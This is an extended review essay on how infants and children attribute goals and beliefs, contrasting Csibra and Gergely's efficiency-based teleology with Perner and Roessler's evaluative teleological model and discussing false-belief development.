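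Csibra and Gergely treat an agent's choice between objects as a clue to its goal, alongside the efficiency of its actions, and say that infants tend to rely on efficiency when the two conflict. But the choices have to form a pattern. *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction* (2026) describes work by Duh and Wang, who found that 14-month-olds attributed a goal to a person who acted inconsistently only if her first three actions had been on the same object. In the 2026 paper's own experiments, infants who saw actions with contrary goals seemed to infer that there were two people rather than one who had changed her mind, although the statistical support in the first experiment was weak (p = .044).

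Three-month-olds cannot yet pick things up, and in Woodward's original task they look equally long at both outcomes. In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023), however, three-month-olds who saw a person always reach for the same object, wherever it was, came to expect an object goal. Those who saw a person always reach to the same place, whatever was there, came to expect a place goal. The infants drew no such inference when the actor's movements were passive.

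These results bear on whether infants understand reaching through their own ability to reach. Infants too young to grasp can practise with "sticky mittens", which toys cling to, and afterwards they respond to other people's reaches much as older infants do. In *Infant action understanding*, a 2024 study, infants who had practised pulling with a cane were more likely to copy the goal of an adult who used one. But Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026), in *Exploring infant action processing*, point out that practice also teaches infants about cause and effect, so the movement itself may not be what helps. Although practice evidently helps, infants do not seem to need it, since Liu and Almeida (2022) note in *Knowing before doing* that untrained infants can expect efficient reaches under some conditions. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) looked for those conditions in five experiments with 152 three-month-olds,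 varying whether the hand lifted an object or changed its state, and whether it did so on contact or from a distance.

A more serious doubt is whether infants use goals to predict actions. Looking longer at a surprising reach shows only how an infant responds once it has happened. A study published in 2012 suggested that 11-month-olds look ahead to the object a hand has previously grasped, even after the object has moved. When Ganglmayer and colleagues (2019) repeated the study in several laboratories for *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, the infants looked ahead along the hand's earlier path, not towards its goal. This result fits poorly with *‘Obsessed with goals’*, where Csibra and Gergely name social learning and predicting an action while it is under way as the two main uses of goal attribution. Infants may be able to judge that an action did not suit its goal before they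 can use the goal to predict the action.

Developmental psychologists have other grounds for caution about findings from small groups of infants. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* (2025) reports a test of the well-known claim that infants prefer a character who helps another up a hill to one who pushes it down. The analysis covered 567 infants from 37 laboratories, some of whom saw characters push an inanimate object instead. Of the infants who saw the helper and the hinderer, 49.34 per cent chose the helper, as expected by chance. Several laboratories have found that infants are sensitive to efficiency, which this study did not test, but no study of the jumping circle has been nearly as large.

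### What effort shows about a goal

In its simplest form, the goal-based model does not rank goals. In 2017 Shari Liu, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Elizabeth Spelke tested whether ten-month-olds can infer how much an agent values a goal from how much effort it will make to reach it. Infants saw a cartoon character jump a low barrier to reach one target but turn back from a medium one. For another target, it jumped the medium barrier but turned back from a high one. Then both targets appeared with no barriers, and infants looked longer when the character chose the target it had been less willing to work for. The character had reached both targets equally often, so the infants could not have relied on how often it reached each one. The result was the same when wider gaps or steeper ramps replaced the higher barriers.

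These infants were inferring something closer to a preference than to a goal. Neither target was better in itself, so the infants lacked the independent fact about value that Roessler and Perner's account would require. They learned which target mattered more to the character from what it was willing to do to reach each one. That could be an early ascription of desire, but an infant could also do it by tracking the most effort the character would make for each target. Later researchers have built computer models of this weighing of effort against reward.

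### Switching on a lamp with the head

The best-known study of efficiency in infants' own behaviour began with a puzzle about imitation. In 1988 Andrew Meltzoff showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a light-box by bending forward and touching it with her forehead. A week later, two-thirds of the infants did the same, though no infant in a control group did it unprompted. If infants expect people to act efficiently, it is odd that they copied this awkward method when they could have used their hands.

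György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király proposed in 2002 that the infants noticed the adult's hands were free and inferred that using her head might have some advantage. To test this, the researchers repeated the demonstration with an adult who pretended to be cold and wrapped herself in a blanket. In one condition she held the blanket with both hands, and in the other she laid her hands on the table. Of the infants who saw her with her hands free, 9 of 13 (69 per cent) later used their heads, compared with 3 of 14 (21 per cent) of those who saw her with her hands occupied. The infants were 14 months old, as in Meltzoff's study, not 18 months as Roessler and Perner state.

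On the goal-based reading, the infants compared the adult's circumstances with their own. The woman holding a blanket had to use her head instead of her hands, but the infants' hands were free. Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, found a similar pattern when an adult moved a toy animal to an endpoint in an unusual way. Infants copied the unusual action more often when the adult could have used a simpler one than when a barrier prevented it.

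The lamp result is weaker than its fame suggests. The groups were so small that if three more infants in the occupied-hands group had used their heads, the figures would have been 43 and 69 per cent, a gap that could easily arise by chance. Every infant in both groups also touched the box by hand, so those who used their heads had not simply judged that to be the best way to light the lamp.

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues offer a simpler explanation in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*: the unusual sight of an adult clutching a blanket may have distracted infants from what she did with her head. According to a press release from the Max-Planck-Gesellschaft, the researchers gave infants five minutes to get used to the blanket before the demonstration. About 70 per cent then copied the head action, whether or not the adult's hands were free. Moritz Daum, who led the group,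 argued that a longer look at the blanket should, if anything, have made rational infants copy less, and concluded that rational thinking could be ruled out at this age. The result undermines the efficiency explanation of the lamp study, but Daum's conclusion goes too far. Distraction by a blanket cannot explain the jumping circle findings, and at most the result shows that infants don't apply the principle when they copy adults.

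Even if the original result stands, it does not favour the goal-based model over the evaluative one. Michael Tomasello and his colleagues remarked that the infants apparently assumed the adult must have had "a good reason" for using her head, and Roessler and Perner take this literally. On their reading, the infant considers what good reason there is for the adult's action. If the adult's hands are busy, her reason for using her head does not apply to an infant whose hands are free. If her hands are free, the infant supposes this must be the proper way to work the device. Making the lamp light up is exciting, and pressing with one's head is the way to do it. These facts both explain the adult's action and give the infant a reason to copy it.

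The experiment cannot separate these readings, because the lamp was equally exciting in both conditions and only the state of the adult's hands changed. The evaluative reading also explains why the infants tried to light the lamp at all. A supporter of the goal-based model must say that infants first identify the adult's goal and then, in a separate step, come to want the same thing.

### Efficiency, association or desire

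Psychologists who accept these results still disagree about how to explain them, partly because of the method. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, reviewed 76 published and unpublished studies and concluded that infants look longer at what merely looks new as well as at what conflicts with their expectations. A longer look alone is therefore weak evidence that an expectation was violated. The jumping-circle study is less open to this problem than most, because infants looked longer at the film with the familiar movement.

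Uithol and Paulus (2014), in *What do infants understand of others' action?*, argue that psychologists have used "action understanding" for a mixture of association and prediction processes. An infant who has often seen a hand go to the left may look left without any idea of a goal. This explanation fits the multi-laboratory findings on looking ahead, but it fits the squeezing rectangle less well. Infants who had seen the rectangle take only the direct route looked longer when it took that route again after an easier one became available. An account based on association would need to explain how they learned to expect the rectangle to change route when they had never seen it do so.

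The opposite suggestion is that infants already ascribe desires and beliefs. Gergely and his colleagues came close to this in 1995, when they described 12-month-olds as taking the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. By 1998 Csibra and Gergely had concluded that the same data could be explained without assuming that infants ascribe beliefs and desires. An infant can expect the small circle to go straight by considering where the circles and the obstacle are and where contact would occur, without representing any of this as something the small circle thinks or wants.

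Csibra and Gergely concede that the experiments cannot show that the infants ascribed no mental states. "To get to the other side" might be shorthand for what the chicken wants, and infants might think in the same shorthand. Their main argument against this is that the mental version requires more of an infant without explaining anything more about her looking. They also proposed a test. Children with autism often have difficulty ascribing mental states, so if goal explanations are abbreviated mental ones, these children should also have trouble with the jumping circle. No one had run the test by 1998, but Csibra and Gergely expected the children to pass.

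On their theory, children later extend the goal-based scheme to cases where it fails, such as pretence and action on a mistaken belief. They compare this to mathematicians introducing imaginary numbers so that every real number would have a square root. The child keeps the principle of efficiency but applies it to a fictional world, which she locates in the agent's mind. Ascribing beliefs and desires also gives her new ways of influencing people. An observer who considers only the facts can stop Max by blocking the path, whereas one who ascribes beliefs and desires to him can tell him that the last bus has gone.

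Looking times suggest that infants expect agents to act efficiently by 12 months, and probably earlier, but they do not show whether infants think of a goal as something an agent wants. Csibra and Gergely have since accepted evidence that seven-month-olds register what others have seen, but doubt that infants under one use this to judge efficiency.

### Goals as the functions of movements

Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly offer a different account of how a child could recognize goals without thinking about minds. In Roessler and Perner's summary, the child treats the goal of an action as the function of a bodily movement. Max's movements with the umbrella have the function of keeping him dry, in the same sense that the heart has the function of pumping blood. On the simplest version, a movement has the function of producing a result if movements of that type have produced it before and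 this movement occurs partly because they did.

For Csibra and Gergely, an action's goal depends on how well the action suits the present circumstances, while for Butterfill and Apperly it depends on history. An action can meet one criterion without clearly meeting the other. If Max always struggles with a broken catch because he once got the umbrella open that way, his struggling has a function but is not efficient. If he improvises a hat from a newspaper for the first time, he acts efficiently, but it is less clear that movements of this type have a history that gives them a function. One clear advantage of appealing to history is that Max's past successes are real events and can help to explain what he does now, even if he gets wet today.

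Roessler and Perner object that the account captures only a thin sense of helping. A surgeon who fits a pacemaker helps a heart perform its function, but not in the way one helps a person. Toddlers who pick up a dropped pen for an adult seem to be helping someone with what she is trying to do. Roessler and Perner also doubt that the notion of a biological function is any easier for a child than the notion of acting for a reason. Butterfill and Apperly had already argued that children need only distinguish things with different functions, without having a theory of functions. Roessler and Perner answer that things with different functions may also have different colours, so a child who sorts them correctly may not be thinking about functions at all.

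Butterfill and Apperly could say that they are describing automatic processing, not infants' thoughts. Roessler and Perner say that the account would then no longer explain how infants recognize actions as goal-directed. Their objection seems right about infants' helping, but automatic processing may be all there is to explain in experiments that measure only where and how long infants look.

### Explaining action without citing causes

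Some philosophers defend goal-based explanations of adult action too. George Wilson and Scott Sehon hold that "Max took an umbrella in order to stay dry" is a complete explanation of what Max was directing his behaviour towards, not shorthand for a claim about what caused his movements. They don't deny that Max has beliefs and desires. Sehon thinks we identify an agent's goal by looking for something that the behaviour would be an appropriate way to achieve, given the agent's circumstances and beliefs, and that would have some value from the agent's point of view. Like Csibra and Gergely, he thinks a goal explains an action by making sense of it, but he considers more than efficiency when judging whether it does.

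Wilson and Sehon have to answer Davidson's question about a person who has two reasons for acting but acts on only one. Suppose a man has left his hat and his tools on the roof, wants both, and climbs a ladder to get the tools. They can say that he was directing his climb at the tools, and that the evidence is that he would have kept climbing if the hat had blown down but stopped if someone had thrown down the tools.

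Alfred Mele objects that this leaves out what makes it true that the man was aiming at the tools. He thinks it must be true because the desire or intention to get the tools helped produce the climb, and the other desire did not. He also imagines Martians who read a man's plan to climb a ladder, paralyse him and move his body up the rungs exactly as he had intended, while he believes that he is climbing. His movements fit his goal perfectly, but he isn't climbing in order to reach it, because he isn't doing anything. According to Mele, a theory that excludes causes can't explain what has gone wrong.

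A non-causalist can reply by asking what would have happened if the man had changed his mind halfway. If the Martians would have carried him on regardless, he was not directing the movement. If they would have followed every change of mind at once, they seem more like an artificial limb, and it is less obvious that he isn't climbing. This deals with much of the Martian case, but Mele can still ask why the man's movements would have changed with his mind, and the natural answer is that something in him controls them. Wilson and Sehon's view is more convincing as an account of what people mean by "in order to" than as a reason to think that action has no mental causes.

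### How a possible future state could explain an action

Roessler and Perner question how a merely possible future state could explain an action, and their doubt applies even to Max and his umbrella. If the wind wrecks the umbrella, his arriving dry will never be more than a possibility. Carrying it can also lead to many other states, such as a wet umbrella and a tired arm. Efficiency doesn't single out staying dry as the goal, because carrying an umbrella in the rain is also an efficient way to get it wet. Roessler and Perner single out staying dry because there is something good about it, so their explanation rests on facts that hold while he is walking.

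*The practical other* traces the disagreement to the source of the "ought" in each theory. Csibra and Gergely rely on a general requirement to take the best means to one's goals, whatever those goals are. Perner and Roessler start with particular reasons, which depend on whether something is worth doing, and count a person as rational if she responds to them.

Csibra and Gergely's defenders can say that their model also rests on present facts. The explanation is supported by a relation that holds now, not by a future event. In these circumstances, this movement leads towards that state more efficiently than the alternatives. This is true even if a gust of wind later prevents the goal from being reached. An observer can also use the relation without finding anything good about the goal. Infants in the 1995 study apparently took one circle's contact with another to be the goal and formed an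 expectation from it, though it is hard to see what is worthwhile about such contact.

The defence works for recognizing goals and predicting what an agent will do next, but less well for explaining why the agent acted. Before he left the house, Max had efficient ways to get to the park, ruin his shoes and reach any number of other states, and he pursued none of them. An umbrella is an efficient means of staying dry, but that does not explain why staying dry became his goal rather than one of these other states. To explain that, we need something more, such as a desire, a history of success or a fact about what is good for him.

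Dance and ritual show the difference most clearly. Schachner and Carey point out that people everywhere watch others perform movements that are not an efficient means to any outside result. They propose that an observer who can find no such result concludes that the movements themselves are the goal. This conclusion is consistent with the principle of efficiency, since the most efficient way to perform a set of steps is to perform them. But the observer has to consider other goals first, because otherwise any movement, however wasteful, would count as an efficient way of making that movement. Why someone would want to perform the steps is a separate question from whether they are efficient.

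## The evaluative teleological model

Josef Perner and Johannes Roessler ask what makes a goal worth pursuing, a question that efficiency leaves open. They have worked on an answer in papers since 2010, and *The practical other*, written with Beate Priewasser in 2018, compares it with its main rivals. They hold that people ordinarily understand others' actions by working out what those others have good reason to do, much as they work out what to do themselves.

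### Reasons as facts

Suppose you go to the cafeteria for something to eat. According to *The practical other*, an observer can explain this with a fact about value, that it would be good for you to eat, and a fact about means, that going to the cafeteria is an effective way to get food. Together these facts give you a normative reason to go. Neither is enough alone, since hunger is no reason to walk to a place without food, and the cafeteria's food is no reason to go there if you have just had lunch.

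The goal only has to be good in a very undemanding sense. Following Elizabeth Anscombe, Roessler and Perner count an action as good in some way if it is fun, interesting, useful, decent or fitting, or if a promise or a job requires it.

On the evaluative teleological model, your reason for acting consists of facts, not your thoughts about them. If the cafeteria is closed, you were wrong to think you had a good reason to go there. Wanting something doesn't give you a reason to get it either. Roessler and Perner borrow Joseph Raz's example of a man who wants to murder his neighbour but doesn't thereby have a reason to do so.

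They also adopt Raz's principle that any fact that gives someone a reason to act can also be the reason for which she acts. Getting wet is unpleasant, and an umbrella is useful for staying dry. These two facts favour Max's taking an umbrella, and they can also explain why he takes it. An observer therefore doesn't need separate accounts of why he should take the umbrella and why he did.

In Cognition and Culture's *If teleology is the answer, what was the question?*, Pierre Jacob argues that a fact nobody has in mind can justify an action but cannot cause it. Perner and Roessler had suggested that one fact causally explains another if the second depends on the first. For example, the food's location explains where you went if you would have gone elsewhere had the food been elsewhere. Jacob replies that mathematical facts can depend on one another without causing one another. He is right that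 dependence isn't enough for causation, but people often explain an event by a fact without knowing the steps in between. Someone who knows nothing about friction can explain a skid by the ice on the road, and a child might explain where you walked by where the food was, without knowing that you had to think of the food first.

### Reasons that other people can share

If reasons are facts about what is good for people, then one person's reason can also give someone else a reason. The fact that Max would find it unpleasant to get wet may be a reason for you to lend him your umbrella, or to tell him it is raining if you know and he doesn't. Roessler and Perner explain that you have this reason because you value Max, and valuing a person partly means being disposed to treat what is good for him as good, full stop. Staying dry is good for Max, so you have a reason to promote it. What you should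 do about it differs from what Max should do only because you have different abilities and opportunities.

The belief-desire model does not link understanding an action to having a reason to help with it. Max's desire and belief can make sense only of what Max does, because no one else has them. An observer who understands him still needs some motive of her own before she will help. If she instead explains his action by facts about what is good for him, those facts already give her a reason to help him. They give her a reason to help with what he is doing as well as to bring about the result. If the catch on his umbrella sticks, for example, she has a reason to free it so that he can carry on.

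Roessler and Perner also speculate about evolution. They suggest that a theory of mental states would be more useful than an understanding of reasons to someone who wanted only to manipulate others, such as a psychopath, because he could predict what they would do without being distracted by reasons to help them. An understanding of reasons would instead have been useful through cooperation. Roessler and Perner offer no evidence for this history and use it mainly to illustrate the contrast. They also acknowledge that someone can see a reason to help and not act on it. A person who understands others only by what she herself finds worthwhile may also find strangers baffling, and so care less about them.

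The step from "good for Max" to "good" depends on valuing Max. An enemy could know that rain makes him miserable, understand why he carries an umbrella, and hide it. Anyone can discover the facts that give Max his reason, but those facts give a reason to help only to people who care about him, or who ought to. Understanding and helping are probably closely linked for a toddler among her family, but calling these reasons "public" overstates the link in general.

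### "Good for Max" and "good according to Max"

A theory that relies on facts about value has to allow for differences between people. Roessler and Perner use the earlier frog example to show how. Suppose Millie is a frog and Max is not, so getting wet is pleasant for Millie and unpleasant for Max. They don't disagree, so an observer can accept both facts, just as she can accept that a shoe fits one of them and not the other.

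"Good according to Max" differs from "good for Max" because it reports Max's opinion, which may be wrong. If he thinks a soaking will cure his cold, then getting soaked is good according to Max but, presumably, not good for him. An observer has to consider a view she rejects to understand that it is good according to Max, but she only has to know something about Max to understand that it isn't good for him. A child who couldn't yet think about opinions could therefore still know that the dog likes bones and her grandmother doesn't, and expect them to act differently.

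The distinction causes some trouble for the theory when two people's interests conflict. *The practical other* predicts that young children won't see the point of taking beads from a rival in a game, because it cannot be desirable both that the rival completes her stack of beads and that she doesn't. But by the frog's standard, winning could be good for each player, and reasons can conflict without contradicting each other. The prediction, which Priewasser, Roessler and Perner have tested, follows only if the child treats each outcome as simply good and cannot accept that two incompatible outcomes might both be good in some way. Perner and his colleagues may be right that young children think this way, but the view that reasons are facts does not imply it.

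### From having a reason to acting on it

People have reasons to do far more than they ever do. To predict what someone will do, an observer must also assume that people do what they ought to do, and then narrow down the possibilities. *The practical other* narrows them by "competency", a term from an earlier paper by Perner and Frank Esken that covers whether a person is able to do something and whether it is her responsibility. If you are hungry, you have a reason to go to the cafeteria. But if you can't walk after a knee operation, no one should expect you to go, though someone else now has a reason to bring you lunch.

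Competency includes access to information. A person can act on an event only if it took place where he could see it or he found out about it in some other way. An adult would say that he has to know about the event, but a child could use a simpler thought about which way he was facing and what happened there. The child could understand pointing in the same way, as a means of turning someone's eyes towards a thing that gives him a reason to act.

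Roessler and Perner's fuller explanation of why Max takes the umbrella includes the words "as he realizes". To realize something is to know it, and a child who has trouble with belief may also have trouble with knowledge. They set aside the proposals that toddlers already have the concept of belief, that they understand knowledge before belief, and that they can think of a person as taking something to be desirable. Instead, they deal with this problem by building on Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff's observation that one-year-olds expect to need contact to move an object but not to influence a person. When a toddler draws her father's attention to a picture book and he looks at it, she can make sense of this because it is a nice book and he is now facing it. Roessler and Perner admit that this scheme works only for responses to features of a world that the child and the other person share.

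The assumption that competent people do what they have reason to do also answers another of Jacob's objections. He notes that the standard false-belief task asks children where Max will look, not why he looked there, whereas a theory of reasons seems to be about why people act. With this assumption, an observer can use Max's reasons to predict what he will do. But the assumption is strong, and it gives no way of ranking the things Max is able to do and has some reason to do, such as taking the umbrella, calling a taxi or staying at home.

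### Max and the moved chocolate

Pure teleology fails when the agent is mistaken. An observer who considers only the facts expects Mistaken Max to go to the green cupboard, where his chocolate now is. When he goes to the blue cupboard instead, she can find no reason for his action.

She can't predict where Max will look just by considering what he had access to. He was out when someone moved the chocolate, so he can't act on the fact that it is in the green cupboard. But that gives her no grounds to expect him at the blue cupboard rather than wandering about the kitchen. Appealing to access also makes it harder to explain why three-year-olds so often choose the green cupboard, since they ought to be unsure if they took access into account. On this theory, young children must therefore understand access well enough to make sense of pointing but ignore it, or fail to apply it, when they answer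 the question about Max.

In Cognition and Culture's *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?*, Jacob asks whether a pure teleologist could recognize a mistake. He discusses toddlers who see a man try to open an empty box when his toy is in another one, and asks how they could think of the empty box as the wrong one unless they ascribed a false belief to him. Priewasser, Perner and Eva Rafetseder replied that it is the wrong box because the toy isn't in it, whatever he thinks. Their reply seems right as far as it goes. A child who assumes that the man wants his toy can see that he is failing to get it and can correct him, but she still can't explain why he chose that box.

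Older children and adults, according to Perner and Roessler, continue to explain actions by reasons but learn to do so within another person's perspective. For Max, *The practical other* describes a procedure that comes to this:

1. The observer keeps a record of what happened where Max could perceive it or hear about it. The record shows him putting his chocolate in the blue cupboard but doesn't show anyone moving it.
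2. She supposes that things are as the record has them. She knows the chocolate is in the green cupboard, but she supposes that it is still in the blue one.
3. She asks what would follow. If the chocolate were still in the blue cupboard, Max would have good reason to believe it was there and to go there to get it.
4. She ascribes the result to Max as what he has reason to think and do from his point of view, and predicts that he will go to the blue cupboard.

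Simulation theorists, who hold that we understand people by imagining ourselves in their place, would also have the observer suppose something false, but they would have her imagine being Max and notice what she then thinks and wants. In the teleological model, she thinks about the chocolate and the cupboards and what they give Max reason to do, without pretending to be him. Nor does she apply a rule that people who don't see an object move will think it is where it was. Such a rule would let her infer what Max believes directly from what he missed, without supposing anything false.

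Perner and his colleagues predict from the second and third steps that children should not be able to say what someone falsely believes, or what he will do as a result, until they can reason about how things would be if circumstances were different. Where the counterfactual question is hard, children should make the same mistakes about the belief. *Belief and Counterfactuality* (Rafetseder and Perner, 2018) tested the connection in 75 children aged three to seven. *The practical other* maintains that neither the theory of mental states nor simulation theory makes this prediction, which counts strongly in favour of the teleological account. A correlation alone wouldn't settle the matter, because a child has to set aside what she knows to answer either kind of question.

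The procedure was designed for the usual tests, in which a person's mistake comes from something he didn't witness, and it doesn't handle every kind of mistake. If Max watched his mother move the chocolate and then forgot, an observer relying on the record of what he saw would wrongly expect him to go to the green cupboard. Mistakes about value are even harder to handle. *The practical other* mentions someone who insists on three full meals a day against his doctor's orders because he thinks they are desirable. The observer can suppose that they are desirable and see that he would then have a reason to eat them, but she can't get that supposition from a list of events he has or hasn't seen.

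An observer may also be able to reach the right answer without supposing anything false. Max put his chocolate in the blue cupboard, and things usually stay where people leave them. Both facts are available to him. If the observer reasoned only from facts available to Max, leaving out a fact that she knows, she could conclude that the blue cupboard is the sensible place for him to look. If children reason like this, their understanding of belief need not depend on counterfactual reasoning.

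### Wanting what seems worthless

The evaluative model assumes a connection between acting and goodness. Many philosophers have held that whoever acts intentionally sees something good in what she is doing, a thesis known as the guise of the good. Anscombe gives the classic argument in *Intention* (1957). If a man says he wants a saucer of mud, but doesn't want it for anything and finds nothing about it appealing, we don't understand him. He needs to give what Anscombe calls a desirability characterisation, a description that shows what is attractive about the thing. Saying that he enjoys the smell would be enough, even if we hate the smell ourselves.

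Anscombe doesn't require that the thing be morally good. She considers Milton's Satan, who says "Evil, be thou my good". We can ask him what is good about evil, and he can reply that by refusing to submit he keeps his liberty.

Michael Stocker attacked the connection between judging something good and wanting it in "Desiring the Bad" (1979). People who are exhausted, depressed or in despair may see clearly that something would be good and feel no inclination to do it. Stocker's example is a politician who used to care a great deal about suffering people and no longer does, though he still believes in the value of helping them. People also want to do harm, and sometimes the harm itself attracts them.

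David Velleman, in "The Guise of the Good" (1992), argues that philosophers have confused desiring something with judging it good. A desire has the direction of fit of a shopping list, so to desire something is to treat it as something to be brought about. This doesn't require judging it good, just as assuming a statement for the sake of argument doesn't require judging it true. A man in despair may be drawn to something because he thinks it worthless. Velleman also objects that Anscombe's Satan isn't very wicked, because he still loves something good. Kieran Setiya goes further in *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007), arguing that to act for a reason, a person need only take some consideration to be why she is acting, without thinking that it counts in favour of the action. A smoker can light a cigarette because she craves one, and say so, without thinking that the craving gives her any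 reason to smoke.

Defenders of the thesis can easily accept Stocker's politician, because they claim only that people who act see some good in what they do. Someone can still see good in an action and not do it. Spite is a harder case. Defenders can say that revenge seems sweet to the person who takes it, or seems to even the score, and the thesis requires only that it seem good in one respect. Sergio Tenenbaum and others compare desires with appearances. A stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight, and harming an enemy may likewise look good to someone who knows it is wrong. But a defender can always find some apparent good after the event, and if "good" then means only "what attracted him", the thesis becomes trivially true.

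The examples affect Perner and Roessler differently, because their theory is about how people understand one another. The politician is a problem for the assumption that competent people do what they have reason to do, though not for the claim that goals must be good. He is well informed and able to help, so an observer who relied on that assumption would wrongly expect him to help. She could count his weariness as a lack of competency, but she would usually learn that he is weary only by seeing him do nothing.

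Spite is more damaging to pure teleology. A pure teleologist looks for something that really is good about an action, not just something that seems good to the agent. If she finds nothing good about hurting a rival, she can't understand why anyone would do it. Yet adults easily understand "he did it to hurt her". Perner and Roessler can say that adults understand it within the man's perspective, where hurting her seems worthwhile. That is plausible for most spite, but if Velleman is right about despair, people understand some actions without finding anything in them that seems good even to the agent.

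### Thinking about facts before thinking about perspectives

Some critics argue that the theory has the order of development wrong, because no one can think about objective facts without already understanding perspectives. Thinking of something as a fact involves distinguishing it from what is not the case and understanding that it is the same for people who see it from different places. A child who can do both already understands that someone else might be wrong about it, which is what the false-belief task is supposed to test.

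Defenders of the theory could avoid this by claiming only that young children respond to facts. But a thermostat responds to the fact that a room is cold, and no one would explain how it works by saying it understands reasons. So it seems that either young children already grasp perspectives, which Perner and Roessler deny, or we still have no account of how they think.

Peters (2021), in *Objectivity, perceptual constancy, and teleology in young children*, examines a closely related argument, which he connects with the philosopher P. F. Strawson. On this argument, to represent something as objective, one must be able to contrast how things are with how they appear. Three-year-olds aren't good at this. When John Flavell and his colleagues let them handle deceptive objects, such as a sponge that looked like a rock, the children often gave the same answer for what an object was and what it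 looked like. They might say that the sponge looked like a sponge, or that it really was a rock.

Peters rejects the argument, drawing on Tyler Burge's work on perceptual constancy. When someone walks away from Tower Bridge, its image on her retina shrinks, but the bridge doesn't seem to get smaller. Her visual system separates the effects of her own movement from the effects of the bridge, and she acts on the latter. It does this without representing any contrast between appearance and reality. Size constancy is partly innate, so a child can treat things as real long before she can say how they differ from what merely seems real. Peters calls this "incipient objectivity" and reserves "advanced objectivity" for the ability to draw the distinction in thought.

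He then argues that pure teleology covers two different abilities. In his example, Anne and Ben are both too young to understand false beliefs. They see Claire, who wants some chocolate, enter a room where an eraser that looks like a chocolate bar is on the table. Anne thinks the eraser is chocolate and predicts that Claire will go to the table. Ben can tell that it is an eraser and predicts that she won't. Both reason from the facts as they see them, but Anne can't yet tell appearance from reality. Her prediction matches the one an adult would make, since Claire will be fooled. A child can therefore predict a mistaken action correctly because she is making the same mistake.

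Perceptual constancy shows that a child can have a stable world to reason about, but not that she treats anything in that world as a reason. Perner and Roessler can add that a child may reason from a fact without thinking of it as a fact. She can think that the chocolate is in the green cupboard, so Max should go there, without also thinking that this is true and might have been false. "Objective" would then describe her reasoning, not what she is thinking about. This lets them resist the claim that she must already understand perspectives. The thermostat is still a difficulty, because they need some evidence that she takes the chocolate's location to favour Max's going there, and hasn't merely learned that people turn up where their chocolate is. Her readiness to help him get it is some evidence, as is any sign that she thinks he ought to go there.

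### Whether teleology-in-perspective is mentalizing

An older child who works out what Max would have reason to do if the chocolate were still in the blue cupboard seems to be thinking about what Max believes. Peters, in *Teleology and Mentalizing in the Explanation of Action*, notes that if teleology-in-perspective involves ascribing beliefs, it coincides with the standard view that people explain actions by mental states. Perner and Esken seem to deny that it involves ascribing beliefs, since they write that a teleologist needn't think of people as having mental representations of events, and that mentalizing matters only in unusual cases. On this reading, the child thinks of facts that hold within Max's perspective and never of his beliefs. Peters adopts this reading and argues, partly from data on how adults explain actions, that the theory is then wrong about adults, who mainly explain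 what people do by ascribing mental states. Jacob assumes the other reading. He calls teleology-in-perspective a "mentalistic" stage of development and says that it matches Davidson's account of acting for a reason.

Perner and Roessler's own papers mostly support Jacob's reading. *The practical other* says that when someone acts in error, we explain what she does by what she believes, wants or finds desirable. Even when she is right, a sophisticated observer relies on her knowing or seeing the relevant facts, and knowing and seeing are mental states. So if teleology-in-perspective is meant to do without mental states, Peters's objection succeeds. Teleology-in-perspective is better read as a theory of what people are doing when they ascribe beliefs.

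Perner and Roessler's account differs from the belief-desire model. Gopnik and Meltzoff rely on a regularity that links beliefs and desires to actions, whereas Perner and Roessler rely on the reason Max would have had if he had been right about the chocolate. Davidson is closer to Perner and Roessler, but he takes Max's reason to be a desire and a belief even when Max is right.

The difference affects more than the prediction about counterfactual reasoning. Roessler and Perner think that an observer who understands other people's perspectives can manipulate them as well as anyone, but still sees them as people who respond to reasons, so the link between understanding and cooperation weakens without disappearing. The two models also treat Warren Quinn's radio man differently. His disposition is enough for a causal explanation, but an observer who uses teleology-in-perspective must find something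 that seems good to him about a radio being on. If there is nothing, then according to *The practical other* she has to give up explaining what he does as an intentional action.

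## When children come to understand false beliefs

Perner and Roessler think that children are pure teleologists until about age four, when they begin to reason within other people's perspectives. Psychologists agree that children's answers to false-belief questions change at about this age, but disagree about what causes the change and whether much younger children understand more than their answers suggest.

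### The change at around four

Wimmer and Perner told children aged three to nine two stories like the one about Max's chocolate. According to the abstract of their 1983 paper, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces, none of the three-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, but 57 per cent of those aged four to six and 86 per cent of those aged six to nine did. Poor memory explains few of the mistakes, because when four- to six-year-olds answered wrongly, they still remembered where the object had been at the start about four times out of five.

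In the next part of each story, the mistaken character wanted either to mislead a rival about where the object was or to tell a friend the truth. Because he was wrong himself, he would send the rival to the object's real location and the friend to the empty one. Children who had correctly said where he would look also got this right 85 per cent of the time, whatever their age. They were evidently reasoning from his false belief and had not pointed to the empty place by chance.

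Later researchers varied the task. Some asked what Max would think or say instead of where he would look. Others presented the move as a trick on him, or replaced the moved object with a crayon box that turned out to contain sweets. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies with 591 conditions. As preschoolers got older, they went from below chance to above chance in every country and on every main version of the task. Age, country and four features of the task together accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in performance. Simpler tasks did not remove the effect of age. According to the summary in *Extended difficulties with counterfactuals persist in reasoning with false beliefs* (Rafetseder, O'Brien and colleagues, 2021), children typically name the object's real location until about three and a half, and predict the mistaken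 search once they are over four. David M. Sobel has since updated the analysis for the crayon-box task and also finds that children improve between three and four.

A child who guessed which of the two cupboards Max would look in would be right half the time. Three-year-olds score below chance because they keep choosing the cupboard where the chocolate is.

### Why three-year-olds choose the real location

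Wellman and colleagues think that three-year-olds lack the concept of belief. On this view, the children can think of Max as wanting the chocolate, which takes only the idea of an inner urge towards something in the world, but they can't yet think of him as having a picture of the world that may differ from the world itself. This explains why they don't choose the empty cupboard. To explain why they choose the full one, we have to add that the children expect people to go where they will get what they want.

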